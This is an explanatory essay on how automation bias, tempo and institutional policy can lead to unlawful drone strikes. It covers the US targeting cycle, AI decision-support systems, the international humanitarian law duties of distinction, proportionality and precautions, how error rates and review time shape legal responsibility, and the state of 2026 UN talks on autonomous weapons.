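# Automation Bias and Institutional Pressure as Causes of Unlawful Drone Strikes

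## How a drone strike is decided and what the law asks of those who decide

A drone strike is an attack that a military carries out with an uncrewed aircraft, or with another weapon based on an uncrewed aircraft's footage. The United States first fired missiles from a drone in combat in 2001. Drones can circle for many hours, so a crew may watch one house for days before anyone shoots, recording far more video than people can view. Militaries have therefore adopted software that identifies vehicles and people in the footage, combines the footage with other intelligence and recommends what to attack. A person still approves the attack and is bound by international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which governs how wars are fought.

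### From the camera to the missile

An American strike on a man in a pickup truck might use an MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that carries missiles and bombs. The pilot, who may be on another continent, flies the drone and releases the weapon. In the next seat, a sensor operator works the camera and, after a missile is launched, keeps a laser on the truck to guide it. Analysts at another base watch the same video and type what they see into a chat window: two adults, perhaps an adolescent, a long object that could be a rifle. People further up the chain of command rarely watch the video as closely, so a good deal depends on whether those who relay the analysts' description to them keep the words "could be".

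An intelligence cell compares the video with intercepted calls, informants' reports and older files. If the staff there think the driver is a fighter, they put him forward in a target nomination, a proposal by a person or a system to attack a person or object. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's US targeting doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a headquarters' intelligence directorate sets the priorities for collection, analysis and validation. A civil-military directorate advises on protecting civilians and protected sites. A legal adviser, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when its members may fire. Some commands also have a civilian harm mitigation team, which maps civilians near targets and proposes less harmful options to commanders. All of these people advise an approving commander, who decides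 whether to strike, and the pilot acts on that decision.

By then the joint force commander, the officer in charge of the whole operation, has already settled part of the answer. At the start of the US targeting cycle, the commander issues guidance on which targets matter most, what counts as identifying one, and who else may validate a target. The crew that has followed the truck for six hours applies the commander's criteria.

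### Planned targets and sudden ones

How much time the chain has depends largely on whether anyone expected the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish deliberate targeting, which produces planned targets, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours. A planned target goes through six phases. The commander sets objectives, staff study the enemy's forces and develop targets, planners match weapons to them, the commander decides and assigns units, the units plan and fly the mission, and analysts assess the result. The commander also issues a no-strike list of places the force should not attack. According to national comments on NATO (2016) targeting doctrine, some entries on such lists rest on policy rather than law, so hitting a listed place is not always unlawful.

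When a target appears suddenly, crews and staff compress most of this into six steps during the mission: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In a comment on the same NATO doctrine, Italy maintained that in dynamic targeting the force obtains positive identification at the "fix" step. Positive identification means establishing that what the camera shows is the intended, lawful target. The force may therefore be making this check while an armed aircraft is already overhead.

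The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold both kinds of targeting to the same general standard of diligence, but they accept that there may be less intelligence on a sudden target. The intelligence must still be sufficient to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it. The joint force commander may accept a higher risk to act immediately against targets he or she designates as time-sensitive, such as a mobile missile launcher or a wanted leader who has just surfaced.

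Many strikes on named individuals combine long preparation with quick decisions. The target may be what the US calls an "on-call" target, meaning that planners have prepared an attack on him without knowing when he will appear. They may have spent a year building a file on him. But if he is driving a truck and a passenger climbed in ten minutes ago, there is no file on the passenger, and someone has to work out who he is before the truck reaches the market. Tempo, the number of targeting decisions a force makes in a given time, matters here because it limits the time available for each one.

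### Where software enters

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a human accepts or rejects. Armed forces have used simpler decision aids for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same figures. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and people often struggle to understand how an input led to an output.

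Such software can be used at several points in the strike on the truck. A detector draws a box around the vehicle in the drone video and labels it. Other software combines the video with phone locations, maps and earlier reports into a single picture for the analyst. A ranking system then ranks the driver against other candidates for attack. The Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting and intelligence platform, built by Palantir, brings such tools together. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by detecting objects in drone footage.

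Ranking is the hardest step for a person to check by looking. An analyst can see on camera whether an object labelled a truck is one, but not whether someone labelled a "probable member" of an armed group belongs to it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe how software can mark someone as a potential target because data on his daily habits correlate with data on people already under suspicion. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that some systems use a person's contacts to predict his links to an armed group or his seniority in it. A shopkeeper whom fighters often phone could score highly on such a measure.

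Blanchard and Bruun report suggestions that software could also improve estimates of civilian harm, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure around a target. They mention a US start-up that has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, some see AI as a way to reduce civilian deaths, while others insist that technology cannot replace professional judgement.

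The word "support" can mislead. Nadibaidze and colleagues use it without assuming that the systems strengthen the human role, since in many cases they appear to diminish it. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reports of Israel's use of such systems since October 2023 that they now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and may constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. However, Nadibaidze and colleagues concede that outsiders without privileged access can seldom establish what part the software played in a given attack.

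Unlike a decision-support system, which only makes recommendations, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. It need not use AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, Blanchard and Bruun explain, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it. Their example of a system that can work either way is the American Patriot air-defence missile, which leaves the decision to engage to its operator in manual mode and engages by itself in "auto-fire" mode. Working conditions could also make the distinction less clear, because an operator who has a few seconds and no second source to consult can do little with the power to refuse.

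### The three duties

The written rules are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and is published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

**Distinction** is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 48 states the basic rule. Under Article 51, civilians lose protection from attack only "for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, so a warehouse that held rockets last spring may no longer be a lawful target.

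In case of doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol obliges the attacker to consider that person a civilian. Article 52 similarly obliges the attacker, in case of doubt, to presume that objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not contributing to military action.

The rule of **proportionality** prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Under Article 51, that harm includes death, injury and damage to civilian objects, alone or together, and the advantage must be "concrete and direct". The article sets no ratio between them. Proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect before the attack, so the number of people killed is not enough to show whether the attack was lawful under this rule.

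Article 57 sets out the duty to take **precautions in attack**. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to minimise civilian harm through their choice of weapons and methods. They must not launch a disproportionate attack, and they must cancel any attack that proves unlawful. They must also give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it and, where several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least. Much depends on what counts as "feasible". Queguiner considers these duties clear standards of conduct, even though their flexible wording allows for mistakes.

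Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the Protocol, but both are subject to customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Customary law includes distinction and proportionality, and the ICRC's *Precautions in attack* matches the precautions required by Article 57 to Rules 15 to 21 of the ICRC's list of customary rules. The Protocol covers wars between states, with a narrow extension, but according to the ICRC the parallel customary rules also apply to wars against armed groups, in which much drone warfare has taken place.

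The rule on how to treat people and objects whose status is in doubt is contested. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts that the Pentagon, in the original 2015 edition of its Law of War Manual, denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status. Critics answered that states widely recognise the presumption as custom, and in 2023 the Pentagon changed the text. Another Lieber Institute post on the revision, also titled *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, quotes the new wording, under which commanders must presume that persons and objects are protected unless "the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. When it announced the update, the Department of Defense said that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. The position on objects remains muddled, because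 Lawfare cites a US Army legal deskbook under which the United States does not apply the presumption to objects as a matter of law.

Under the Protocol, the test is whether doubt remains, while under the American manual it is whether the available information points to a military objective. That information can include a software label. The manual leaves commanders to decide in good faith how much information they need to overcome the presumption.

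### Who can keep or break each duty

Article 57 places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It also requires an attack to be cancelled once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, without specifying who must cancel it. A speaker at a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) interpreted the duty of precautions as continuing up to the attack and sometimes into it, and as falling on whoever has the authority and the practical ability to act. Some states have declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level, but the speaker saw no reason to read the treaty that way. On the speaker's reading, a sensor operator who spots a child has legal duties of her own if she has the authority and the means to stop the strike.

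| Person | Duty most at stake | How this person keeps it | How this person fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor operator | Precautions | Keeps the surroundings in view, reports a new arrival | Zooms in until bystanders leave the picture |
| Video analyst | Distinction | Reports doubt as doubt | Turns "possible rifle" into "rifle" |
| Intelligence cell | Distinction, precautions | Checks a nomination against a second, recent source | Forwards an old file or an unchecked score |
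| Legal adviser | All three | Asks which facts support the classification | Reviews only the summary |
| Approving commander | Proportionality | Weighs a current estimate of civilian harm, picks a smaller weapon or waits | Approves with no estimate |
| Pilot | Precautions | Aborts when the scene changes | Releases because the approval still stands |
| Joint force commander | All three, across many strikes | Sets strict identification criteria and allows time for checks | Sets loose criteria or a pace that rules checks out |

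The commander who approves the strike on the truck has the most authority over it but often sees the target less directly than anyone else involved. If an analyst missed the adolescent, the commander judges proportionality using the wrong civilian count, perhaps in good faith. Whether such an error also breaks the law depends on what each person could reasonably have known and done.

### Names for errors of judgement

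Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. Blanchard and Bruun quote a looser definition, in which people trust a machine's output over their own critical thinking. Accuracy belongs in the definition because someone who follows a very reliable detector may be behaving sensibly. To show bias, an investigator needs to know how often the aid was right and what else the person could have checked.

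Automation bias produces two types of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. For example, the software labels an irrigation pipe as a mortar tube, and the analyst passes the label on even though her screen shows water running from the pipe. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the software raised no alert. For example, the software shows no civilians in a building, and the crew fails to notice a family walking in. Psychologists trace both errors to how people divide their attention when a machine does part of the task.

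People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they reject an automated recommendation they should have followed. For example, a commander who remembers last week's false alarm may dismiss a correct warning that a target building is a clinic, an error that greater distrust of machines would not prevent.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes, and it can occur without any automated system. An analyst convinced that a compound shelters fighters sees men carrying long bundles and reports weapons, when a colleague without that conviction might have reported firewood. A software label can also create the initial belief, which what the analyst sees then appears to confirm. In that case, an outsider cannot easily tell whether automation bias or confirmation bias caused the error.

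Suppose the missile destroys the truck and the driver turns out to have been a farmer. The software had labelled him a probable fighter, the analyst had agreed, and the commander had approved the strike within a minute. The analyst may have trusted the label too much. She may also have been in the eleventh hour of her shift with other nominations waiting, under a command that wanted more strikes than before and had cut the staff who checked for civilians. The failure may therefore have started in her judgment, her working conditions, the institution's choices, or all three. These causes call for different remedies, since training an analyst to doubt the software does little if she has no time to check its labels.

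## When relying on a wrong recommendation breaks the law

The death of the farmer in the truck does not by itself prove that anyone broke the law. A court would want to know what information the approving commander had, what else she could have checked, and why she had only a minute to decide.

### The reasonable commander and the honest mistake

Lawyers call the usual standard the "reasonable commander" test. Its best-known wording comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the UN court that tried crimes from the Balkan wars of the 1990s. In 2003 it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected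 excessive civilian casualties. The test protects a commander from being judged in hindsight on facts she had no way of learning, but not if she ignored information she had. If the drone's video showed the driver unloading seed at a barn and she never opened it, a court could find that she should have known what it showed.

How thoroughly someone must check a recommendation before relying on it depends on the word "feasible" in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) takes its definition from a 1996 weapons treaty, which defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Opening a video feed is nearly always practicable, but calling a second drone away from a convoy under fire may not be.

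Lawyers disagree about whether a commander broke the law if he sincerely believed the driver was a fighter but a careful officer would have doubted it. Some think an honest belief is enough to clear him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg took roughly that view in 1948, when it acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of wantonly devastating northern Norway. The judges thought he may have been wrong about the military need but had stayed "within the limits of honest judgment" on the situation as it appeared to him. Others think the belief must also be reasonable. The Galić judges leaned that way, holding that where a victim's status was in doubt, prosecutors had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed him to be a combatant.

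The argument for requiring only an honest belief is that judges in a courtroom easily underestimate how confusing a battle was. The objection is that this standard rewards commanders for not looking, since a commander who checks nothing has no reason to doubt. Targeting software strengthens the objection, because a high-confidence label can produce a sincere belief in a few seconds. In the farmer's case, though, the disagreement may matter less than it seems. Under either view of distinction, a commander whose belief was sincere but careless has still failed to verify the target as Article 57 requires.

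### What a state answers for and what a person answers for

A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if nobody intended one. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The articles do not generally require fault, although a particular rule may. The duty of precautions is a duty to take care, so a claimant has to show that the force failed to take a feasible step. If the force took every feasible step and still hit a civilian, there may be no breach.

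The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral body the two countries set up after their war, applied this reasoning in 2004. In June 1998, crewed Eritrean jets sent to bomb the airport at Mekele in Ethiopia dropped cluster bombs near a school and killed dozens of civilians. The commission held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, without finding that Eritrea had meant to hit the neighbourhood.

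War crimes are charged against individuals and require a guilty mind. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which US planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply agency. An ICTY committee concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. Everyone from the leaders to the aircrew had relied on a mistaken target nomination made by people rather than an automated system.

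Whether recklessness is enough for a guilty mind depends partly on the court. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, that word covers someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The Galić judges agreed, and excluded mere negligence. The International Criminal Court's Rome Statute is narrower. It prohibits "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, and its general rule requires intent and knowledge. In 2009 judges of that court held, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, that this general rule does not include recklessness. Under the Statute, a mistake of fact can also excuse a defendant if it negates the mental element, and a sincere belief that the farmer was a fighter would probably do so even if it was foolish.

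Supporters of the wider standard worry that without it, someone who does not care whom he kills would go unpunished. Opponents worry that, because commanders knowingly risk civilian lives in almost every battle, a loose standard could turn ordinary decisions under uncertainty into crimes.

Automation bias is hard to fit into either standard. A reckless person is aware of a risk and takes it anyway, but an officer who trusts a label too much may feel no doubt, so the bias could protect him. If his instructors have told him that the software nominates a civilian one time in ten, he will find it harder to claim it never occurred to him that the label might be wrong, and headquarters staff who have seen the test results will find it harder still.

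### Verifying a nomination that software made

Article 57 was written with human intelligence staff in mind and contains no instructions for checking a software score. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) works out what the duty to verify would mean for such a score. He notes that most legal writing on these systems concentrates on the operator who approves or rejects a recommendation. Wolf looks mainly at decisions other people make before a name reaches the operator's screen.

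Wolf divides the process into stages. Lawyers and commanders decide which class of people the force may lawfully attack, such as active members of an armed group. The force chooses a method for sorting individuals into that class, for example analysts alone or analysts with software, and the features to sort by. The software then classifies a particular man as a member, and an operator confirms or rejects the result. After that the force has to find him, and it may follow the wrong truck. Wolf points out that soldiers who meet a uniformed enemy only need to classify him, but a force that picks names from a database must also identify the person later.

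Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at each of these stages. Suppose planners gather careful evidence that a factory is a military objective, then order the crew to bomb from so high that it cannot tell the factory from civilian ones nearby. If the duty covered only the planners' research, sloppy identification during the attack could undo that research without breaking the law. The same reasoning extends the duty to the people who choose a classifier or set its threshold, who might otherwise fall outside it because they may never see a nomination.

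In Wolf's account, carrying munitions for an armed group can itself make a person a lawful target, but changing phones often cannot, because it is only a proxy, a sign that tends to accompany membership but may have an innocent explanation. A uniform is also a proxy, but usually a very good one. Where fighters wear no uniform, software combines many weak proxies into a score. In Wolf's illustration, someone who shows all ten of a system's proxies has a 90 per cent probability of belonging to the target class. With nine, the probability might fall to 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which is missing.

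The first precaution, on this analysis, is to measure how often the system is wrong. Wolf calls the errors false positives, meaning civilians whom the system classifies as targets. Until the force knows their rate, it cannot tell how much a further check would help. A measure that halves the errors removes ten wrong nominations from every hundred if two in ten are wrong, but only one from every two hundred if one in a hundred is wrong. A very high rate that operators do not correct could make the whole method indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful however difficult or expensive it would be to improve.

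The error rate has to be the share of nominations that are wrong, and other figures can make the software seem much more accurate. In a hypothetical city of one million people, 20,000 are fighters. Software that finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the civilians would nominate 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so about 35 per cent of its nominations would be wrong. An operator who caught half of these errors and never rejected a real fighter would still approve 4,900 civilians, more than a fifth of everyone approved. The same effect appears whenever fighters are a small part of the population that the software screens.

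Raising the threshold reduces such errors but makes the system miss more real targets. In another of Wolf's examples, the force nominates only people who show every proxy. One nomination in a hundred is wrong, but the system misses half of the real targets. A commander who accepts 90 per cent of the proxies will find more fighters but also endanger more civilians. Wolf treats setting this threshold as a precaution in its own right, which the commander must weigh.

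The operator's job is to catch the errors that remain, and Wolf describes two ways of doing it. The first is a plausibility test, in which the operator looks at the proposed target and some of the underlying data and judges whether the recommendation seems right. Wolf is not optimistic about this test, because operators probably can't retrace the whole calculation in the time that military operations usually allow. Its value also depends on their training, their working hours and how understandable the system is. The second is to check a feature the software has not used, and its value depends heavily on the quality of that feature. Wolf cites as an example, without vouching for it, a reported practice in Gaza in which operators checked only whether the person nominated as a target was male, which does not protect male civilians.

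Wolf's argument is weak on feasibility. He considers a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages, including slower operations and missed targets. He says this differs from the proportionality test, but he doesn't explain how to compare a civilian spared with a fighter missed. "Practicable or practically possible" could also be read more strictly, as requiring a force to take any precaution it can, even if it then strikes fewer people. Wolf's reading gives a commander more room to argue that the military disadvantage of a second check was too great. He does hold that no military disadvantage can excuse an attack that fails the minimum requirements of distinction or the rule of proportionality.

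Measuring the error rate also requires testing, and Human Rights Watch reports that militaries are adopting AI faster than they can test it. Results from one war may not apply to another. Wolf gives the example of software trained where most fighters came from one ethnic group and most civilians from another. The software may learn to treat the fighters' ethnicity as a sign that someone is a fighter, and then misclassify civilians of that ethnicity elsewhere.

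### Estimates of civilian harm

A strike on a correctly nominated target must still be proportionate. Software can estimate how many civilians a given bomb would kill, and some forces require a higher commander's approval when the estimate exceeds a set number. In *The Erosion of Human(e) Judgement in Targeting?*, Jessica Dorsey objects to what she calls "quantification logics". She is concerned that numbers replace a judgement that the law leaves to a person.

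Suppose software estimates that a strike on a house will kill two civilians, and the commander may approve any strike expected to kill fewer than five. She approves it because two is less than five. That comparison leaves out what the strike would achieve. Two deaths might be excessive if the target is a part-time courier, but not if he is about to fire rockets at a town. The estimate may also be wrong. If it is based on mobile-phone signals, it could leave out children who carry no phone, and the screen might not show the omission. Human Rights Watch describes such a decision-maker as applying the law to a representation of the situation that she cannot test. Dorsey and Bo argue that cognitive bias, system error and speed distort human oversight of targeting as a whole.

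Without a casualty estimate, a commander's judgement of proportionality may depend on her temperament. If she has to read "two civilians, possibly five" before she approves a strike on a house, she cannot easily persuade herself that the house is empty. Her legal adviser can question the figure, and investigators can later compare it with the number of civilians killed. The figure is also evidence of what she could have expected, which is central to the reasonable commander test.

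This reply seems right against anyone who would do without numbers. It is less convincing where commanders treat a ceiling as permission to strike, because they then stop deliberating once the estimate falls below it. A record of why a commander approved a strike would help show whether she treated the ceiling this way, particularly if it included the advantage she expected, what the estimate left out, and any strikes she had turned down even though they were under the ceiling.

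### Can a force plead a shortage of time that it created?

Human Rights Watch argued in a briefing for UN discussions on military AI in June 2026 that a force that shortens the time for verification by choosing an AI-enabled method of warfare cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for omitting feasible precautions. The briefing's example of shortened time is Project ASGARD, a prototype targeting system that British forces tested in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

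Article 57 supports this argument well, since it covers the choice of means and methods as well as the final check of a target. Wolf reasons differently but reaches a similar position, treating the choice between a slower and a faster way of classifying people as a stage at which the force must take precautions. If staff chose the faster way knowing that it left thirty seconds for each check, they made that time limit part of their plan.

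The law of state responsibility has a comparable rule. A state cannot plead necessity, meaning that only a breach could save it from grave peril, if it contributed to the emergency. However, that rule concerns excuses for a breach, whereas feasibility helps to decide whether there was a breach. Human Rights Watch supports its claim about feasibility by citing the article by Dorsey and Bo, not a treaty provision or a judgment that settles it. Human Rights Watch also changes its wording within a few lines, from what a force "should not be able to" do to what it "cannot" do.

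The main difficulty is that haste sometimes has a military purpose. A crew that strikes a rocket launcher before it can fire has also chosen to be quick, and the definition of feasibility includes military considerations. A faster system may even leave more time for verification, if staff use the hours it saves that way.

So the claim looks sound in a narrower form. Time pressure that comes from the enemy or the target can limit what is feasible. When the pressure comes from the force's own decision to process more nominations, the force has to justify that decision and show why it could not have hired more reviewers or struck fewer targets. This applies mainly to the state and the people who set the tempo. An officer whose headquarters gives her thirty seconds to review a nomination did not create the time pressure, and it is difficult to blame her for skipping a check she had no time to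 make.

### One approval under two policies

Suppose that software nominates the farmer as a target because fighters often phone him. They call because he repairs their trucks along with everyone else's, which does not make him a fighter. An informant's report in another database describes him accurately, and finding it would take five minutes. An officer with authority to approve strikes looks at the nomination for thirty seconds and approves it, although nothing about the target is urgent.

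In the first version, standing orders require a second source that does not depend on the phone data. The officer has access to the other database but does not search it. She has disobeyed an order, which may be an offence under her own country's military law. She has very probably also breached the duty to verify. That duty exists without the order, but the order is strong evidence that the search was feasible, since her own force expected officers to make it. The state is still responsible for her failure, because under the International Law Commission's articles a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs even when they exceed their instructions.

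A war crime is much less likely. She believed the man was a fighter, so she probably lacked intent under the Rome Statute. Under the wider standard in the Galić case, a prosecutor would have to show that she saw a real chance that he was a civilian and accepted that risk. Her superiors could face questions about supervision, but they would be harder to hold criminally liable as commanders, because that liability depends on a crime by a subordinate under the Rome Statute.

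In the second version, the policy requires no second source. If the officer has the same database and the same five minutes, she could still be in breach of IHL, because complying with a policy does not prove that she did everything feasible. If instead she has forty nominations to clear in twenty minutes and no access to the informant's report, she may have done all that was practicable for her, in which case any breach lies with the people who designed the process.

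Lawyers for those who wrote an approval policy could argue that Article 57 doesn't cover them, because it binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and someone who wrote a policy in March did not plan a particular attack in June. Wolf reads the duty as covering every stage, which weighs against this argument. So does the opening of Article 57, which calls for constant care to spare civilians in military operations generally. The argument is of little help to the state, because both the policy and the strike are its own conduct.

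The second policy also raises a harder question about criminal liability. If its designers know that one approved nomination in ten is a civilian, they can expect about a hundred attacks on civilians in a thousand strikes, though they cannot tell which strikes those will be. A prosecutor might argue that they accepted a known risk and so were reckless, or even that they knew what would happen in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that in each strike the force aimed at someone it thought was probably a fighter. No international court appears to have ruled on the point.

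### What states have agreed about automation bias

States have said little about automation bias, and none of it is binding. The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which dozens of states have endorsed, comes closest to a binding rule. Under it, endorsing states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration doesn't set a minimum review time or a number of reviewers, so an endorsing state could train its officers well and still give each of them only thirty seconds to review a recommendation.

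A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on possible elements of a new instrument on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The group's negotiating draft of December 2025 (CCW GGE, 2025) listed measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" separately from measures against bias in data. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the group's last session, urged states to keep the passages on human judgement, realistic testing and predictability, and did not mention automation bias.

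The session ended on 5 September 2026 with a final report that Human Rights Watch called "significantly watered down" in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The status of the agreed language on human control is also disputed. According to a UN transcript, Turkey stated for the record that it understands the references to control and human judgement to create no legal standards beyond existing IHL.

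The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not produce a binding rule either. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries had pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as the Associated Press explained in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

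Even if these talks produce a treaty, it might not cover the officer with the thirty-second check. The negotiations concern autonomous weapons, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that a remotely operated drone may leave decisions about targets and force entirely to its human operator. Human Rights Watch has asked for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, which would cover her software. For now, protecting her and the farmer from automation bias depends on the general duty of precautions. Wolf suggests that this duty can require a force to choose suitable operators, train them to recognise biased nominations, limit their hours and give them time to review, but only as far as each is feasible.

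## Why a human check fails to catch a wrong recommendation

An officer with plenty of time can still approve the strike on the farmer without looking for the informant's report. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since the 1990s, at first mainly in pilots and plant operators and later in doctors. They wanted to know why people who have the means to catch a machine's error so often don't use them.

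### From a shortcut to a shift of attention

Deciding carefully takes effort because a person has to gather and weigh evidence, including evidence against her first idea. People often save that effort with a heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives a good enough answer most of the time. In an influential 1996 account, the American psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka proposed that people use automated recommendations in the same way. The recommendation becomes a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", a phrase that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) still use in *What is Human in Judgment?* to describe the problem in military software.

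The officer takes the label "probable fighter" as the answer to the question she was about to investigate, so she sees no reason to search the other database. Omission errors can arise the same way, when she takes the absence of an alert as her answer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes a later argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to seek other evidence or to process all the evidence they have.

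A shortcut explains why a reviewer might never open the drone video, but it doesn't easily explain why one would watch the driver unload seed and approve the strike anyway. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) offered an explanation based on attention. They combined research on automation bias with research on complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine that seems to be working.

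In their model, how readily a reviewer relies on the software at first depends on her own attitudes and on how reliable it has been. She also has other work, such as watching a chat window and reading a second nomination. She shifts her attention from the task the software seems to handle to the ones that seem to need her. As a result, she looks at less of the evidence, or looks at it without taking it in. Usually the software is right and nothing goes wrong, so she learns that a lighter check was enough, and her next check is lighter still. If she notices the software making a mistake, she trusts it less and starts checking again.

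That last step may seldom happen in a drone campaign. A pilot finds out within minutes if the autopilot drifts off course, but a reviewer may never learn who was in the truck. If the force records the dead driver as a fighter because the software labelled him one, the reviewer will count the strike as another correct recommendation.

Under this model, a reviewer can miss errors without being lazy or admiring machines. A busy person sensibly moves attention to where it seems most useful, and this fails only when the software is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as novices. Most of the research they reviewed concerned older, simpler aids, but the problem probably persists with newer ones. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which a modern language model's wrong answers swayed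 physicians' diagnoses.

### The effort of checking

Researchers long thought automation bias arose only when people were doing several things at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017) tested that view in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of 40 studies, six of them in health care. They rated each task for verification complexity, meaning how hard it is to check whether the aid is right. They found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically when they had to diagnose something and the answer was hard to check. They also warned that few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

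Classifying a person as a fighter resembles diagnosis more than monitoring. Video alone cannot settle the question, so a reviewer may have to read phone records and find out who the callers were and whether they had an innocent reason to call. If Lyell and Coiera are right, taking away the reviewer's other duties would not be enough to protect against automation bias.

A wrong recommendation seems to lead to more errors when people check less. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, studied people prescribing drugs with software that issued alerts. Participants spent less effort verifying prescriptions when they had the software, and when it was wrong, those who verified less made more errors.

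Seeing the reasons for a nomination would probably help the officer more than seeing a confidence score. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles in which more information about the reasons for the software's advice helped people judge when to follow it, but confidence scores did not. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports a similar result from hiring, where showing ratings on several factors worked better than showing a single overall score. If the officer sees only "92 per cent" beside the farmer's name, she has nothing to investigate. A list of the calls that produced the score might lead her to ask what the man does for a living, though she would need time to read it.

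### How a better system can let more errors through

According to Lyell and Coiera, research had consistently found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The finding supports a slightly narrower claim, because the aids also differed in consistency, and periods of lower accuracy remind users to check. Still, the inference fits the attention model, because a reviewer who almost never sees an error has little to keep her looking for one. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, gives clinicians the same warning about AI that rarely errs.

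A more accurate targeting system could lead a force to approve more wrong targets if reviewers come to trust it and catch a smaller share of its errors. In a hypothetical example, software nominates 1,000 people for attack, and 100 of the nominations are wrong. Human reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, so 20 wrong targets pass. The force then buys a better system that makes only 50 errors in 1,000 nominations. The reviewers come to trust it and catch only 30 per cent of its errors, or 15, so 35 wrong targets pass, which is 15 more than before.

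The general formula is:

wrong targets approved = nominations × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

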